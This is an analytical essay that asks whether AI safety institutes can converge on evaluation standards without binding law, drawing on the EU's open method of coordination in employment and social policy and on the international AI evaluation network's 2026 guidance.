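# Can AI safety institutes converge on evaluation standards without binding law? Evidence from the EU's open method of coordination

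## The EU's open method of coordination and the network of AI safety institutes

The open method of coordination lets European Union member states align national policies without passing EU law. Governments agree on common objectives and indicators, report on what they have done, and review one another's reports. A government that falls short faces no fine or court case. The EU has used the method since the late 1990s, mostly for employment and social policy. It is a standard example of soft law, meaning agreed guidelines or commitments that no court or authority can enforce.

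AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI and develop ways of testing it. Since November 2024, an international network of them has tried to make their tests more alike without binding rules. The EU's open method of coordination also lacks binding rules, but it is much older and researchers have studied it closely, so it offers evidence on how far voluntary coordination can go. The comparison is limited because EU governments coordinate policies for their own labour markets and welfare systems, while the institutes coordinate measurements of products that private companies make.

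### Why the EU relies on soft law here

The treaties leave employment and social policy largely to the member states. On employment, the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2020) requires the EU to respect national competences, and the cooperation measures it permits may not harmonise national laws. On social policy, Article 153 of the same treaty lets the EU set minimum requirements by directive in some fields, such as working conditions and health and safety at work. For combating social exclusion and modernising social protection, it allows only measures that encourage cooperation, "excluding any harmonisation" of national laws.

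Governments still had reasons to coordinate. *Tracing the Social OMC from its origins to Europe 2020* (Barcevičius, Weishaupt and Zeitlin, 2014) describes how governments preparing for the single currency in the 1990s feared that mass unemployment would damage its credibility. Austria, Finland and Sweden joined the EU in 1995 and strengthened the group of countries that wanted a European social dimension. Centre-left parties then won power across much of the EU, and the 1997 British election removed a veto. The Amsterdam Treaty of that year included a new chapter on employment.

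In November 1997 the European Council, which brings together the heads of state and government, met in Luxembourg and decided to apply that chapter before the treaty took effect. This decision started the European Employment Strategy, the model for the open method. The leaders copied the approach from monetary union, where governments had converged on economic targets under joint surveillance (European Council, 1997). A country that missed the monetary criteria risked exclusion from the euro, but missing an employment guideline carried no comparable penalty. Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working life, reported that the leaders also failed to agree on many of the ambitious targets proposed before the summit.

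The method got its name in Lisbon in March 2000. The European Council's *Presidency Conclusions* (2000) described it as a means of spreading good practice and achieving "greater convergence towards the main EU goals". EU leaders extended it to social exclusion, research, business policy and the information society. They also set targets for raising the share of people in work from an average of 61% to as close as possible to 70% by 2010, and the share of women in work from 51% to more than 60%. The EU began coordinating on pensions in 2001 and took first steps on health and long-term care in 2004. In 2006 it merged its work on social inclusion, pensions and health into a single process.

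Since the early 2010s, most of this coordination has run through the European Semester, the yearly cycle in which the EU reviews national budgets, economies and social policies. The Semester mixes hard and soft law, since some of its budgetary and economic rules can lead to sanctions while its employment and social guidelines cannot. This makes the later evidence harder to interpret, because a government that acts on a social recommendation may also have the budget rules in mind. According to Barcevičius and colleagues, the Social Protection Committee, a group of senior national and Commission officials, decided in 2011 to continue the older social process alongside the Semester, with its own objectives, reports and peer reviews.

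### One cycle, from objectives to recommendations

The first employment guidelines show how a cycle works. The Commission, the EU's executive, proposes guidelines, and the Council, made up of national ministers, adopts them. Under one guideline for 1998, member states were to offer every unemployed young person training, work practice, a job or similar help before they had been out of work for six months. Unemployed adults were to get a fresh start within twelve months. Governments had up to five years to meet these targets, or longer where unemployment was particularly high.

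An objective of this kind needs an indicator to show who is meeting it. For the youth guideline, an obvious candidate is the share of young people who pass the six-month mark without an offer. The best-known indicator, the at-risk-of-poverty rate, comes from social policy. It measures the share of people whose income, adjusted for household size, is below 60% of the national median. It was one of 18 measures of social inclusion produced in 2001 by a group of experts under the economist Anthony Atkinson.

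Each government then writes a national report. In the employment strategy, this was an action plan that turned the guidelines into national targets and measures, along with an account of what the government had already done. The European Council expected every country to take a position on every guideline, but also expected countries in different situations to choose different solutions. One government might meet the youth guideline with apprenticeships and another with subsidised jobs.

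In the next stage, peer review, the Council examines the national reports with advice from the Employment Committee, which has two members from each member state and two from the Commission. The social process added a more informal review in 2004. According to Barcevičius and colleagues, a host country presented one of its policies to officials and independent experts from several other countries, often with a visit to see it in practice. There were eight to ten of these seminars a year, each lasting a day and a half, with 30 to 40 participants.

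After the examination, the treaty allows the Council to issue recommendations to individual countries but does not require it to. A country that disregards a recommendation on employment faces no penalty. The social process was even weaker before 2010, with no formal recommendations or official EU targets. Instead, the Commission gave its view of each national report in a country profile.

The results feed into a joint report to the European Council, whose conclusions shape the next guidelines. In the early 2010s, the Commission opened each round of the Semester with a survey of economic priorities. Governments submitted their programmes in April, the Commission proposed recommendations in May, and ministers adopted them by July. If the ministers changed the Commission's draft, they had to explain why in writing.

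The method therefore includes some legal duties. Article 148 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (EUR-Lex, 2012) requires governments to take the employment guidelines into account and report every year on their main measures. They have to take part in the procedure, but no authority can make them reach a given result.

### The AI safety institutes and their Network

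The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes in November 2023, and Japan followed in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes these three as technical government bodies with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. Their main activity is testing AI systems for risky capabilities, such as aiding cyberattacks or the misuse of biology and chemistry. They also do research, help develop standards, and connect governments with companies and scientists.

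The institutes' resources varied widely from the start. The British institute had about £100 million until 2030, while the American one had $10 million for 2024/25. The AI Office, which represents the EU, differs more fundamentally because it also regulates the European AI market. That power comes from EU law, not from cooperation with other institutes.

The Network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It has ten members: Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. France takes part both directly and through the EU. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced that the group had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science after a meeting in San Diego in December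 2025. MLex reported the change under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’*. The meaning of the change is disputed.

At the same time the UK became Network Coordinator, a role in which it has mostly turned members' discussions into documents. In February 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, a summary of where members agreed and disagreed. They agreed on fairly general principles: evaluators should state their purpose, describe their methods so that others can repeat the test, and report how uncertain the results are. They had not settled how much information evaluators should share, or how flexible a common report template should be. The Network's first guidance document followed in July, when members met in Seoul. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and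 open questions in AI measurement* (2026) names tests of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, as a priority for the next round.

Neither the Network nor its coordinator can require a member to adopt a test, or a developer to hand over or change a model. The Network's guidance consists of recommendations, mainly for third-party evaluators, the outside organisations that test models for companies and governments. Members also have their own agendas. The American institute hosted the San Diego meeting, and NIST (2026), the US standards agency, states that the institute will continue to advocate US interests in the Network.

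Joint work is also optional. In one exercise, members tested how well AI models follow safety rules in different languages. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) lists nine of the ten members as participants, all except the United States.

The Network's approach is softer than the EU method. EU governments have a treaty duty to report on employment policy each year, but neither the announcement of the Network's new name nor the July guidance requires members to report on how they test.

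### How an institute tests a model

Suppose an institute wants to know how well a language model can find mistakes in laboratory instructions. It collects 200 short procedures with one error in each and asks the model to find the errors. The fixed set of 200 tasks is an AI benchmark. The AI evaluation is the whole test, including its purpose, settings, scoring and report. Definitions of these terms have not yet converged. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, uses "evaluation" for the set of tasks and "testing run" for the larger activity, and notes that others use the terms differently.

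On the first attempt, the model finds 40% of the errors. Some of the failures are poor evidence of its knowledge of laboratory work, because the model misinterprets the question or refuses a harmless request. When the testers reword the instructions and let the model reason for longer, the score rises to about 60%. This is capability elicitation, which means adjusting prompts, settings and tools so that a test measures what a model can do. Without it, an institute may report a weakness in its own prompt as a weakness in the model.

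Elicitation can also overstate what a model can do. If testers keep adjusting until the model does well on the questions they will report, the score no longer shows how it would do on new ones. The Network therefore recommends separate sets of questions, as a rule of thumb: a handful to look at by hand, roughly 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% for the final score. With 200 procedures, the institute might explore with 4, tune on 150 and keep 46 for the final score.

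Scoring is also difficult because a correct answer may be worded differently from the answer key. The key may read "steps 3 and 4 are in the wrong order", while the model writes that the acid goes in too early. A simple program that compares the words would mark the model wrong. Many evaluators instead use a judge model, a second AI model that grades the answers against written criteria. The judge also makes mistakes, so the Network advises evaluators to compare a sample of its grades with those of human graders.

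### Convergence of method, result and decision

Two institutes can converge in method, result or decision, and any of these can happen without the others. They converge in method if they test in the same way, in result if they get the same score for the same model, and in decision if they draw the same conclusion from the same score.

Two institutes could run the laboratory test with the same 46 final questions, prompt and judge model and still get different results. One might find that the model answers 28 questions correctly (61%), and the other 24 (52%). They may have accessed the model through different companies. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science points out that providers can serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities, for instance by compressing it or lowering the limit on the length of text it can handle. Chance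 also plays a part, because a model's answers can vary between runs even when testers set the usual randomness setting to zero. In a test this small, a difference of four answers shifts the score by about nine percentage points.

Institutes can use "the same method" to a greater or lesser degree. The Network wants scoring to be comparable in every case, but it is more flexible about prompts and settings, since a prompt that suits one model may make another perform below its ability. Two institutes could follow the guidance faithfully and still use different prompts and settings to test the same model's capabilities.

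Now suppose both institutes get 61%. The first compares this with a score of 50% for trained laboratory staff and advises its government to ask the developer for stronger safeguards. The second compares it with 85% for senior specialists and sees no reason to act. Better measurement alone would not lead them to the same decision, because they disagree about what level of ability should cause concern. The July guidance places the interpretation of results outside its scope.

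EU governments agreed on goals, such as a higher employment rate, and let each country choose how to reach them. The Network has instead started with testing methods and lets each member decide how to act on the results. Findings about the EU method therefore cannot be applied wholesale to the Network, and each part of the method has to be compared separately: common objectives and indicators, peer review, national reports, and public comparison, which may create domestic pressure. Joint testing exercises are the institutes' nearest equivalent to peer review. Declared testing standards raise the same doubt as national reports about whether they change practice or only describe it. All of these parts also raise the question of what keeps an agreement in place when nobody can enforce it.

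## What two decades of evaluations found about the EU method

Most evaluations of the EU method found that it changed how governments think about employment and social policy and how their ministries work together, but that the policies themselves changed less. No evaluator could determine how much the method had contributed to higher employment or lower poverty. Their conclusions differ partly because they set different standards for success.

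### The Commission's five-year review

The first large evaluation came in 2002, after five years of the European Employment Strategy. The Commission and the member states had agreed that each country would study its own policies, following a common list of themes, and that the Commission would assess the EU labour market as a whole. According to European Sources Online's *European Employment Strategy* (2002), independent experts generally carried out the national studies, but national employment ministries supervised them. The ministries therefore oversaw national evaluations of a strategy they had helped design and had to put into practice.

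The European Parliament's *Social policy agenda* (2002), which summarises the review, reports more than 10 million new jobs since 1997, 6 million of them taken by women, and 4 million fewer people out of work. The Commission concluded that the improvement was structural and did not simply reflect a good economy. It also reported that national policies were converging. For example, public employment services were stepping in earlier, and some countries had changed their taxes and benefits to encourage people to work.

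None of this shows what the strategy itself contributed, as the Commission soon partly conceded. The European Commission's *Communication on the future of the EES Extended Impact Assessment report* states that the precise impact of employment policies "could not be isolated". The same document cites simulations in which the EU would have had 5–6 million fewer jobs without recent reforms and wage moderation. But those simulations compare an EU with reforms to an EU without them, so they don't show how many of the reforms governments would have made without coordination. The national studies didn't help much either, because they contained only a few specific examples of programmes that the strategy had changed.

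### Case studies inside governments

Academics tried to fill this gap by studying how individual ministries used the method. *The Open Method of Coordination in Action* (edited by Zeitlin, Pochet and Magnusson, 2005) collects studies of the employment and social inclusion strategies in eight countries, from Sweden to Italy. They found that governments had begun to think differently, for instance by aiming to raise employment and not just to reduce unemployment. Some policies had changed too, most clearly on gender equality, but the method affected procedures more deeply. Governments learned from one another mainly by recognising that they had problems in common, and seldom copied a particular programme.

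A second collection, edited by Heidenreich and Zeitlin (2009), extended the research to Poland and the Baltic states, which had joined the EU in 2004. It was more favourable, concluding that the method had contributed significantly to reforms of policy and procedure despite many institutional barriers.

Case studies can trace how an idea travels from a meeting in Brussels to a national bill. They are less useful for judging how large the effect is across the EU, because each covers one or a few countries and the researchers did not all use the same methods. Some of the people evaluating the method had also worked on it, though this does not make their findings wrong. Kröger (2009), in *The Open Method of Coordination*, points out that several scholars in the field had written reports for governments holding the EU presidency or had helped develop the indicators.

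### The evaluation of 2007

In 2004, a review led by former Dutch prime minister Wim Kok criticized governments for not treating the Lisbon Strategy as their own and the Commission for being unwilling to name those that fell behind. EU leaders responded in 2005 by cutting the number of guidelines from about 100 to 24 and relying less on rankings. In 2007, the Commission hired outside consultants to assess whether the revised system worked.

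Toulemonde (2010), one of the evaluators, explains in *Una evaluación del Método Abierto de Coordinación* that the team thought it impossible to establish what governments would have done without coordination. It used contribution analysis instead. The evaluators wrote down each step by which coordination was supposed to lead to reform, then collected evidence on whether each step had happened and what else might have caused it. They held 70 interviews in 18 countries and wrote 16 detailed country studies, four in each of four fields: ageing, better regulation, regulated professions and lifelong learning. In each field they chose countries known for doing well or badly.

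One evaluation concluded that coordination had a small, incremental effect on reform agendas in most member states. About 70% of respondents said that governments had learned from one another, although most of these respondents were involved in the process. The evaluators had also expected pressure from other governments to unblock stalled reforms, but found that it did not.

Toulemonde counts the overall result as a success, but the standard was low. The evaluators and the Commission's steering group had agreed that coordination would pass if it influenced reform agendas in at least half of the countries, even marginally, such as by making a reform slightly better or faster. They argued that nobody could reasonably expect more from such a soft instrument. In a 2006 report for the European Parliament, the economist Iain Begg had held the method to a stricter standard, that it must lead governments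 to act differently than they would have without it. He thought it far from evident that it did.

Lifelong learning in Estonia and Greece shows what a small effect could look like. Both countries based new strategies on the EU guidelines, and in both, public debate took up the EU's indicator, which is the share of working-age adults who took part in training in the previous four weeks. Estonia adopted its strategy in 2005 and changed how employers, employees and the state share the cost of training, but participation stayed well below the EU target of 12.5% and Estonia's own target of 10%. Greece passed a law in 2005 to reach 12.5% by 2010, but had put no significant initiative into practice by the time of the evaluation. Whether these are successes depends on whether they are judged by the debate, the law or the number of people in training.

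The evaluators also found that coordination worked best where governments had come to describe a problem in the same terms, with agreed indicators and a shared view of which solutions work, though few of their interviewees had mentioned this. Reaching this agreement usually took ten years or more. The work on ageing began in 1999 and was nearly complete in 2007. The AI safety institutes are unlikely to have that long for any one test, since developers release new models every few months.

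### Ideas, procedures, policies and outcomes

The evidence is strongest for a change in ideas. Büchs (2009), in *The Open Method of Coordination*, draws on twelve years of research and concludes that where the method matters at all, it mainly affects how governments frame and justify their policies. The best-known example is activation, the principle that welfare systems should move people into work as well as pay benefits. It spread through much of Europe in these years, and several researchers think the method helped. In Germany, the government cited the European Employment Strategy when it defended the Hartz reforms, which cut benefits for the long-term unemployed. The method's influence there may have been limited to providing arguments for a reform the government already wanted.

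There is also fairly good evidence that procedures changed. Kröger lists studies that found better national statistics, closer cooperation between ministries, and more consultation with charities and campaign groups. However, the findings on participation conflict, and a larger number of studies describe a closed process among officials and experts that hardly involved parliaments, trade unions or employers.

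The record on policies is more mixed. Some of the studies that Kröger reviews credit the method with a shift towards activation, while others see no policy change. In *Recalibrating the Open Method of Coordination*, a literature review that started from 52 journal articles, Borrás and Radaelli (2010) argue that results were uneven because the EU often used tools that worked against its own purpose. Fixed targets and monitoring from above got in the way when it wanted governments to experiment, and it had no good way of dealing with governments that went their own way when it wanted convergence. They recommend choosing tools based on how well governments understand a problem and how much they would gain from solving it together. In some cases, they think the EU should not use the method at all.

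The AI institutes face a similar choice, because fixing prompts and settings in a common template too early could stop them from finding better ones.

Another way to study policy change is to count how many of the EU's recommendations governments carry out. In 2006 the Commission issued 50 recommendations, about two per country, along with 133 less formal points to watch. Around 60% of people surveyed for the 2007 evaluation thought these had some influence. Country recommendations have since become central to the European Semester, so their implementation rate is an obvious test of whether coordination works.

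Such a rate is easy to misread. If a government carries out two of five recommendations, its rate is 40%, but if one of the two was already in its election programme, the EU influenced at most one. The rate also depends on what the Commission asks for, because publishing a plan is much easier than raising the retirement age. Partial measures are also hard to score. At the end of 2006, the Commission recommended that Slovenia give people more reasons to retire later. The government prepared a reform, then delayed it and cut it back significantly. According to Toulemonde, the public was not worried about the long-term cost of pensions, a party representing pensioners was in the governing coalition, and the ministries coordinated poorly. An evaluator could reasonably score this as some progress or as very little.

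The method looks weakest on outcomes. Employment did rise in the fifteen countries that belonged to the EU before 2004. Büchs reports that their employment rate reached 67.3% in 2008, up from the 61% that EU leaders took as their starting point in Lisbon, and that unemployment fell from 10.1% in 1996 to 7.1% in 2008. EU leaders had expected more work to reduce poverty, but the poverty rate rose from 15% in 2000 to 17% in 2007. The share of workers living in poverty was 8% in both 1996 and 2007.

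### Optimists and pessimists

Scholars have drawn opposite conclusions from this record. Optimists argue that soft law suits a union of very different welfare states, because each can look for its own way to reach a shared goal. They also think regular discussion can change what officials believe and value. Such a change may last longer than compliance with a rule that a government never accepted.

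Pessimists see other problems besides the lack of sanctions. Governments coordinate social policy without binding rules, while the single market and the monetary union bind them by law. Competition may push social standards down, and limits on public deficits leave less money for training or childcare. Governments are also unlikely to adopt advice that fits badly with their country's existing institutions. Martin Lodge studied coordination on pensions and on the information society, and found that both lacked essential components of a working system. He concluded that such methods demand a lot from participants and are the wrong way to bring about reform in the EU.

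Büchs argues that the two camps are largely answering different questions. Optimists ask whether and how the method influences national policy, while pessimists ask whether it strengthens European welfare states or at least protects them from cuts. The spread of activation is evidence on the first question, and the rise in poverty is evidence on the second, so both camps could be right.

Büchs also suggests how the two findings may fit together. Activation can mean offering unemployed people training and support, or it can mean lowering their benefits and making the conditions stricter. Governments short of money had a reason to prefer the second version, and they could use the EU's language to make it sound respectable. In the fifteen countries, spending on unemployment benefits and early retirement fell from 1.95% of GDP in 1996 to 1.25% in 2006. Much of that fall reflects lower unemployment,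 but after adjusting for this, Büchs finds a small decline in these benefits, while spending on training did not grow.

This account is plausible, but the figures cannot confirm it, and Büchs does not claim that they do. They show only what happened to welfare states while the method was in place, and poverty might have risen further without it. The figures do rule out the more hopeful claim that coordination was enough to bring poverty down.

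Evaluators could disagree about the AI institutes in the same way if the institutes' methods converge but their decisions do not. Those interested in measurement would call that a success, while those who want safer AI might not.

### Why it is hard to attribute changes to the method

The EU method has no comparison group of member states that did not take part, because all fifteen joined the employment strategy at the same time and later members took part once they had joined the EU. Countries outside the EU are a poor substitute, because they differ in other ways and often receive similar advice from elsewhere. Toulemonde notes that the International Monetary Fund was already coordinating work on ageing in the early 1990s, almost ten years before the EU. In Ireland, interviewees credited progress on regulated professions to a recommendation from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich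 countries.

Many reforms were also already under way. Portugal took a first step towards pension reform in 2000. The turning point came in 2005, when public spending peaked, voters elected a new government, the EU revised its budget rules, and the new guidelines appeared. People in Portugal told the evaluators that coordination had added some pressure, but the evaluators gave more weight to the change of government, the budget rules, and public awareness that the system was in trouble. Because so much happened in one year, even a detailed case study has to rely on the judgement of those involved.

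A national policy that matches an EU guideline may not show influence from Brussels, because governments help to write the guidelines. Büchs (2008), in *The Open Method of Coordination as a 'two-level game'*, describes how governments and other groups first try to shape the common objectives and then use them selectively at home. A minister who wants to reform unemployment benefits can argue for a guideline on the subject in Brussels and later cite it in parliament. The country then appears to have followed the guideline, even though the minister had planned the reform first. Interviews do not fully solve the problem, since governments sometimes want to share the blame for an unpopular reform with the EU and sometimes want all the credit for a popular one.

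The business cycle also makes the strategy's effect hard to isolate. The strategy began just as Europe was entering several years of good growth, so employment indicators would probably have improved anyway. Ireland is an extreme case. *Impact Evaluation of the European Employment Strategy in Ireland* reports that unemployment fell from 220,000 people in 1993 to 65,000 in the second quarter of 2001. But it had already fallen to 127,000 by the second quarter of 1998, the first year in which the employment guidelines applied, so about 60% of the fall came before the strategy could have had much effect.

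The European Commission (2003) replied to this objection that long-term unemployment continued to fall between 2000 and 2001, from 3.5% to 3.1%, although economic growth slowed from 3.4% to 1.5%. If the boom alone had been responsible, one might expect the improvement to stop. The continued fall is some evidence of a structural change, but a single year is a weak test because employment usually reacts to a slowdown with a delay.

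An evaluation's result can depend heavily on the dates chosen. During the financial crisis, unemployment in the same fifteen countries rose from 7.1% in July 2008 to 9% in June 2009. The method hardly changed in those eleven months, but an evaluation that used the later figure would have reported a much less impressive result.

The AI institutes can measure the effect of their cooperation more easily than governments can, because a government cannot observe the same labour market both with and without coordination. Several institutes can test the same model twice, first with their own methods and then with a shared one, and see whether their scores move closer together.

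### Convergence without coordination

The 2002 review counted the convergence of national policies as an achievement. For indicators such as unemployment or poverty, economists measure convergence in two ways. Sigma-convergence is a falling spread between countries, usually measured by the standard deviation, which shows how far countries typically lie from their average. Beta-convergence occurs when the countries that started in the worst position improve the most.

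Catching up and a falling spread often occur together, but not always. If a country with 6% unemployment and a country with 18% swap places, the laggard has more than caught up, but it now leads by as much as it used to trail, so the spread is the same.

Neither measure identifies the cause. For example, three countries in a recession might each have 4% unemployment in normal times. The recession has added 2 percentage points in country A, 6 in country B and 14 in country C. A recovery then halves the increase in each country.

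| | Unemployment in recession | Unemployment after partial recovery | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 6% | 5% | −1 |
| Country B | 10% | 7% | −3 |
| Country C | 18% | 11% | −7 |
| Standard deviation (percentage points) | 5.0 | 2.5 | −2.5 |

The spread in unemployment rates has halved, and the country that started with the highest rate has improved the most. For each extra percentage point of unemployment at the start, a country's rate fell by a further half a point. Both forms of convergence occurred even though none of the three governments adopted a guideline, wrote a report or met the others. If they had launched an employment strategy during the recession, an evaluator could easily have credited it with the whole change.

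Countries can also converge while their average outcome gets worse. Both measures of convergence can be calculated for poverty between 1997 and 2007 from the country figures Büchs collected. The standard deviation across the fifteen countries fell from 4.7 to 3.4 percentage points, and the countries with the most poverty in 1997 tended to do better over the decade than those with the least. The countries therefore converged by both measures, but their average poverty rate, counting each country equally, rose from 14.7% to 15.3%.

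The gap narrowed partly because Greece reduced its poverty rate from 22% to 18%. But much of the convergence came from poverty rising in the best-performing countries, although EU leaders had promised to reduce it. The rate rose from 8% to 13% in Finland and from 8% to 11% in Sweden.

The scores that AI safety institutes report could converge just as misleadingly. Suppose three institutes test a model with their own versions of a benchmark and get 50%, 60% and 70%. A year later they test a much stronger model and all get 98%. The scores now agree only because the tasks are too easy for the stronger model, which hides the differences between the institutes' methods. On a harder benchmark, the institutes might disagree as much as before.

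## Agreeing on common objectives and indicators

Until the end of 2001, EU governments had no agreed way of measuring poverty. In their first national plans on social inclusion, submitted that summer, some countries counted people below an income line but drew the line at different levels. Others used an absolute standard of poverty or counted people who depended on benefits, and a few gave hardly any figures. Readers therefore could not compare poverty across countries. In December the governments adopted 18 common indicators, known as the Laeken indicators after the district of Brussels where EU leaders endorsed them.

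### How the EU chose its indicators

Agreeing on the indicators took nine months. In March 2001 EU leaders asked for a set by the end of the year, and a new sub-group of the Social Protection Committee took on the job. The Belgian government also commissioned a study from Anthony Atkinson and three other researchers, which more than 270 experts discussed at a conference in Antwerp. The committee followed most of the study's advice.

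Atkinson, Marlier and Nolan, in *Indicators and Targets for Social Inclusion in the European Union*, describe the principles for choosing the indicators. The indicators had to measure social outcomes rather than the means of achieving them, so they cover the level of education people reach but not what a country spends on schools. Governments could therefore accept common measures without adopting a common policy. Everyone also had to agree on whether a rise or a fall in an indicator counted as progress, and the data had to be reasonably comparable across countries.

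The 60% line used for the at-risk-of-poverty rate is a convention. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, had adopted it in 2000, partly because in several countries it gave results similar to the earlier line of half the mean income. The committee also included the shares of people below 40%, 50% and 70%, to rely less on a single cut-off. It avoided calling everyone below the line poor, because a household with a low income may have savings or own its home.

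The committee could work quickly because it began with what Vanhercke and Lelie, in *Benchmarking social Europe a decade on*, call the "low hanging fruit", indicators on which governments already nearly agreed and for which comparable data existed. Housing had no common indicator at first. Health care was harder still because its quality is difficult to assess and much of the evidence comes from asking people how they feel. According to Barcevičius and colleagues, the EU first adopted indicators for health and long-term care in 2006, and the committee had to fill gaps with a new list in 2008.

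The original indicators also became outdated after ten countries joined the EU in 2004. Some of these countries had both low inequality and low living standards. Few of their people had incomes below 60% of the national median, so they ranked among the best performers on poverty. In 2009, governments agreed to add an indicator of material deprivation, which measures how many people have living conditions severely limited by a lack of resources.

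### What shared statistics contributed

A common definition is of little use if each country collects its data differently. From 1994, the European Community Household Panel used the same questionnaire in most member states. Most of the figures in Eurostat's (2003) report on the 18 indicators came from two EU-wide surveys.

Some governments still preferred their own figures. The panel's results arrived late, and critics doubted its income data for several countries, including Belgium and the United Kingdom. The panel's replacement, which most countries launched in 2003 or 2004, let governments use national registers as well as surveys. Atkinson and colleagues thought this might be the only way to get governments to trust the results, but they worried that the figures would be less comparable. Countries also defined households differently.

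A government can accept an indicator and still dispute the result. Denmark insisted that income should include the benefit of living in a home one owns, which other countries' figures left out. The EU eventually published two poverty rates for Denmark, one with this benefit and one without. AI safety institutes could similarly report a score under shared settings next to the score under their own, with little extra work.

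Differences in data can also affect targets. The EU wanted to bring the share of early school leavers below 10% by 2020. Some countries were already below that level at the start, while others were far above it. *The early school leaver count* (2019) attributes the gap to differences in the available data as well as in schools and society.

### Vague objectives and numerical targets

The objectives were much less precise than the indicators, and a government of any party could accept them without changing its policies. In December 2000, EU leaders agreed to make work, resources, rights and services more accessible, to prevent the risks of exclusion, to help the most vulnerable, and to mobilise all relevant bodies.

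Vanhercke and Lelie argue that the objectives could hardly be specific, because they needed every government's consent and had to last for years. In their view, the objectives still encouraged a balanced approach, for example by treating access, quality and financial sustainability as equally necessary parts of good health care. The history of health policy only partly supports this argument. Governments accepted those three aims early on, but failed to commit to coordinating health care in 2002 and again in early 2004.

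Numerical targets were harder to agree on. The Commission proposed a poverty target in 2000, but governments postponed the decision. Two years later the Social Protection Committee rejected a target based on the at-risk-of-poverty rate, arguing that a single income measure did not fit a problem with many dimensions. In 2010 EU leaders agreed to reduce the number of people at risk of poverty or exclusion by at least 20 million by 2020. They reached agreement by compromising on the measure, which combined low income, material deprivation and living in a household with very little work. Each government could also choose the indicator for its own national target.

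A numerical target can also divert effort from where it is most needed. Suppose the poverty line is €1,000 a month, ten people have €950 and ten have €500. A government with €500 a month to spend can bring the ten better-off people up to the line, which halves the number below it. If it gives the money to the ten poorest people instead, each gets €50 and the number below the line stays the same. A government that cares only about that number will therefore help the ten better-off people.

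As a partial safeguard, the Laeken set also includes the gap between the poverty line and the median income of the people below it. In this example, the gap starts at 27.5% of the line, grows to 50% if the government helps the better-off group, and shrinks to 25% if it helps the poorest. Reporting the gap alongside the poverty rate reveals a choice that the rate alone would hide.

Critics think something similar happened with jobs. EU leaders promised "more and better jobs" in Lisbon, but their target was an employment rate. *La politique des indicateurs* (Salais, 2003) examines how the employment strategy moved from the unemployment rate to the employment rate. The choice matters because a government can reduce unemployment by moving older workers into early retirement, but this does not raise the employment rate. However, almost any job counts in full towards the employment rate, because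 the usual statistical definition requires only one hour of paid work a week. Splitting a full-time job between two people therefore raises the rate without creating more work.

Raveaud (2007) concluded that the EU's employment strategy never put job quality firmly on its agenda and instead promoted more flexible jobs. Social Platform, a network of European social organisations, likewise objects in *National employment, skills & poverty reduction targets* that the EU's later target of 78% employment by 2030 counts jobs and ignores their quality.

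Governments might have neglected job quality even without a target, so this evidence is only suggestive. A numerical target also doesn't guarantee effort. The EU had targets for both employment and poverty in the 2010s, and the Employment Committee and Social Protection Committee's *Assessment of the Europe 2020 Strategy* found that the EU was close to its employment target but unlikely to meet its poverty target.

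### What the Network agreed in February 2026

The Network has a short statement of principles from February 2026 and a longer guide from July, but no equivalent of the Laeken indicators. Its members have not chosen a common benchmark or set a target score for models.

The statement came out of the San Diego meeting two months earlier. AISI lists eight areas of consensus, which amount to the following advice for evaluators:

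1. Decide what the evaluation is for before developing or running it, and say so in the report.
2. Describe the methods and the reasons for them, so that others can repeat the test.
3. Fit the prompts and settings to the purpose, which may be to find a model's best performance or its performance in normal use.
4. Check the quality of the design and the results, for instance by reading transcripts, even on a small budget.
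5. Report each evaluation separately, including how the testers elicited the model's capabilities.
6. Make the main findings understandable to people who are not specialists.
7. Strengthen validity by estimating uncertainty and testing under realistic conditions.
8. Consider different languages and cultures, since safeguards may not work equally well in all of them.

Like the EU's social objectives, these points are hard to object to and leave plenty of room for interpretation. Under the third, one institute could test a model set up to perform as well as possible and another could test it as ordinary customers use it, and both would be following the consensus.

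Members left five questions open. Should an evaluation start from a risk model, a theory of how the tested ability could lead to real harm? What should evaluators do first when money and time are short? How much should they publish? How flexible should a report template be? And how should they test a whole AI system, such as a customer service chatbot with its filters and tools, rather than the model inside it?

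AISI summarises essays that individual institutes had published on three of these questions by July. The French institute recommends that evaluators with few resources start with the decision their work will inform and ask which results would change it. They can then run light tests and go deeper only where they find something. This is sensible advice for a single institute, but it could make the members' methods diverge, because their governments face different decisions.

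Singapore's institute took on the testing of whole systems. It suggests identifying the relevant risks, building a realistic test environment, and measuring both the outcome and how the system reaches it. It would grade with a combination of fixed rules, judge models and people. Canada's institute argues for as much openness as possible about purpose and method, but would withhold sensitive material such as test questions on biological weapons or cyberattacks.

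The essays contribute to a debate and do not bind the other members. The Network's July guidance, for example, still leaves the question of priorities open.

### The July 2026 guidance and its American source

*Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, turns some of the principles into instructions. It takes its three principles for designing a test from NIST AI 800-2, the US standards agency's draft guide to automated benchmark tests, and refers readers to that draft for more detail at nearly every step.

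The American influence was already visible in February. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) calls the consensus "preliminary" and presents it as reflecting much of the American institute's own work, including the draft. Büchs found that EU governments likewise tried to shape common guidelines to suit themselves. Starting from an existing text probably saved time, as it did for the Laeken indicators, which built on a list the Commission already used. But the Network's guide now depends on a document that one member controls and may still revise.

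The guide is for third-party evaluators who use existing benchmarks and grade the answers with software. It does not cover AI agents, attempts to break through a model's safeguards, or a model's tendencies to behave in certain ways (propensities). It also excludes building new benchmarks, assessments that need subject experts, interpreting results, and measuring how much better people do a task with a model than with, say, an internet search (human uplift).

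The Network, too, has agreed on what was easiest. Governments need to know about uplift and safeguards if they worry that AI could help a novice make a biological weapon, and about agents if they worry about automated cyberattacks. The guide may still be useful to them, because many of its practices also apply to agents, but it settles only the easier part of their problem.

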